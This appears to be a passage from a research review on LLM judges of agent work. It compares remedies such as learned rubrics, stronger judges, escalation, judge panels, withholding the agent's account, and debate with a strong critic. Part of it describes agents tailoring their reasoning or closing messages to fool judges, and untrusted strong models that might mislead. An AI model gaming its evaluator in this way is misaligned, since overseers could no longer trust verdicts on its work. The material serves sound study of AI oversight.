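Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only indirect evidence that the comments are right, because authors often use Codex to make the change, and agents sometimes act on wrong criticism. The rate is 46% for proposed changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people.

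Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the reviewer could do. Even with a small fraction of the reasoning the coding agent had used, the reviewer found many of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. But limiting reasoning hurt the reviewer's performance more on model-written code than on human-written code, so a reviewer that does little reasoning may be weakest on the code it was built to check.

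### Rubrics learned from labelled runs

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to write the judge's grading instructions, which people usually write by hand. The program tests a set of instructions on runs with known outcomes, identifies the wrong verdicts, rewrites the instructions and repeats. The judge model never changes, and people can read and edit the finished rubric.

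On held-out τ-bench runs, the false acceptance rate fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the learned one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper calls it roughly half. The learned rubric corrected only three of the generic rubric's false acceptances and introduced no new errors, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.248).

The same 7-billion-parameter model was both agent and judge, so the experiment did not test a weaker model judging a stronger one. The method also needs labelled runs. If a stronger agent fails in new ways, the team would probably need new labels, as with the judges that Singh and colleagues trained on older models' answers.

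### A stronger judge

Replacing the judge with a better model is the simplest remedy, and it often reduces false acceptance. In Li's coding study, GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer failed patches than the two other judges but rejected more sound ones. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy also made fewer false acceptances but more false rejections than the GPT-4.1 models.

Using a stronger judge does not help with every task. In Advani's false-success test, where guessing scores 0.5, the reasoning model o3-mini never scored above 0.55. Stronger judges also did not reliably help on Yang and colleagues' maintenance tasks, where the requests did not state the limits. So a team should find out why its judge is wrong before paying for a larger one.

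Price and delay aside, a stronger judge becomes the weaker model again once the agent overtakes it.

### Escalating doubtful cases

A weaker judge can decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. Which error this reduces depends on which verdicts are re-examined. Anthropic's gate re-examines only the actions it blocked, which reduces false rejections. To reduce false acceptances, a team has to re-examine acceptances, which are usually most of the verdicts.

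Doubtful cases are hard to recognise. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's database check on only 56.2%. If the team escalated only the conversations where the two verdicts differed, a person would review about 2% of all conversations, and most of the disagreements with the database check would remain.

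Stated confidence has a similar weakness. The models Kaddour and colleagues tested gave most failed attempts a high chance of success, so a team that escalated only attempts with low estimates would miss those failures.

Disagreement between two different kinds of check is more informative. Im's judge and fixed rule disagreed on about 22% of the conversations. If those had been sent to a person, the person would have seen 47% of the conversations that the judge passed and the database check failed. Little of the person's time would have been wasted, since about nine in ten of the conversations sent had failed the database check. But the person would have seen none of the conversations that passed both the judge and the rule but failed the database check, which were 23% of the total. These figures follow from Im's published rates, but Im did not test such a system.

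### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 40% of failed runs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 35% of failed runs, and a rule that all three must agree accepts only 6%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, both rules still accept 40%. Requiring all three to agree also rejects more successful runs. If three independent judges each reject 20% of successful runs, together they would reject 49%.

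Real judges share many of their errors. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4 in Li's coding agent, the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, which could have been due to chance. The scores from all three judges, which came from two companies, showed a clear gain of 10 to 16 points, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error.

A panel of judges can correct one member's quirks, such as an odd reading of a policy, but it cannot correct a leniency towards strong agents that all its members share. Li's web evaluators shared such a leniency. A minority veto, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, cannot correct a shared leniency either.

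Another option is to give the judges on a panel different jobs. You et al. describe systems in which one judge raises objections, another extracts the facts and a third decides. These judges may make more varied errors than several models asked the same question, but if they all work from the same incomplete record, none can supply the missing information.

### Withholding the agent's account

If a judge believes what the agent writes about its own work, the team can remove that text from the judge's input. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' reasoning in 800 web runs but left the actions and results unchanged. The rewritten reasoning raised some judges' false acceptance by up to 90%.

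Ordinary closing messages did much less harm in Li's and Advani's tests. The remedy is therefore most useful when an agent may have learned to tailor its messages to the judge, for example after training with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

The judge in *APEX-Agents* (2026) receives the task, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and one written criterion at a time. It doesn't receive the trajectory, so it sees very little of the agent's prose. Its false acceptance rate was 1.3% and its false rejection rate was 1.9%. These rates are low partly because each criterion is specific, so they don't show how much withholding the trajectory helped. They are also per criterion, so the chance of an error on a whole task can be higher. If a task has four criteria and the work must meet them all, a 1.9% false rejection rate on each gives about a 7% chance of wrongly failing sound work,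 assuming the errors are independent.

Withholding the agent's account from the judge can also cause errors, because the judge no longer sees honest admissions of failure. Without the agent's explanation, an unusual but correct step may look like a mistake.

### A strong critic before a weak judge

In a debate, strong models argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the results of the main 2024 experiments as mixed. Khan and colleagues found clear gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters, a setting closer to judging an agent's finished work.

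Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming contest problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, writes an argument for or against it. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

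| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, false acceptance fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while false rejection stayed about the same. The first Qwen result depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

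The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's argument. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking when it had a critic. It worked through the solution itself in only 16–31% of the reviewed cases where its verdict was right, compared with 67–82% without a critic. This explanation of when critics help is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

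The judge reached almost the same verdicts after a single critique as after a full debate, so a team can skip the later rounds of argument.

This is the most direct test of a remedy with a weaker judge, but it doesn't show why a team would keep that judge. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so the team could have used the strong model's verdict directly and done about as well. It has to pay for the strong model either way. A separate weak judge makes more sense if the team doesn't trust the strong model to be honest, but the test gave these critics no incentive to mislead. The tasks also required only single answers, so the results may not apply to long trajectories.

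### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it mainly reduces | Best evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Both | Krumdick and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 7B's kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.63 | Somebody must check each answer, and a wrong one causes false rejections |
| Guidance on what is allowed | Both | Yang and colleagues: false acceptance fell from 67–92% to 8–26% | Somebody must write the rules, and a long policy can make a strong judge too strict |
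| Fixed rule | False acceptance | Im: caught all 11 forbidden changes and rejected 2 of 55 correct conversations | Needs the permitted outcome in advance, and missed 29 of 53 wrong decisions |
| Running code and opening files | Both | Trębacz and colleagues: more serious faults found, with fewer false alarms | Time, and access to the agent's environment |
| Tuning for fewer false alarms | False rejection | Trębacz and colleagues: authors act on 52.7% of comments | Misses more real faults |
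| Learned rubric | False acceptance | Quinn and colleagues: three fewer false acceptances, possibly by chance | Labelled runs |
| Stronger judge | False acceptance | Li: 40% of failed patches accepted, against about 66% | Price, delay and more false rejections |
| Escalation | Depends on which verdicts get a second look | Anthropic's gate: false rejection fell from 8.5% to 0.4% | False acceptance of overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17% |
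| Panel | Errors the judges do not share | Jain and colleagues: a veto by four of 14 judges caught 31% of invalid feedback, against 19% for a majority | Several model calls, and shared errors remain |
| Withholding the agent's account | False acceptance | *Gaming the Judge*: rewritten reasoning alone misled judges | Loses honest admissions and useful explanations |
| One critique by a strong model | False acceptance | Elasky and colleagues: down 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of five pairings | A call to the strong model, and no gain in the other two pairings |
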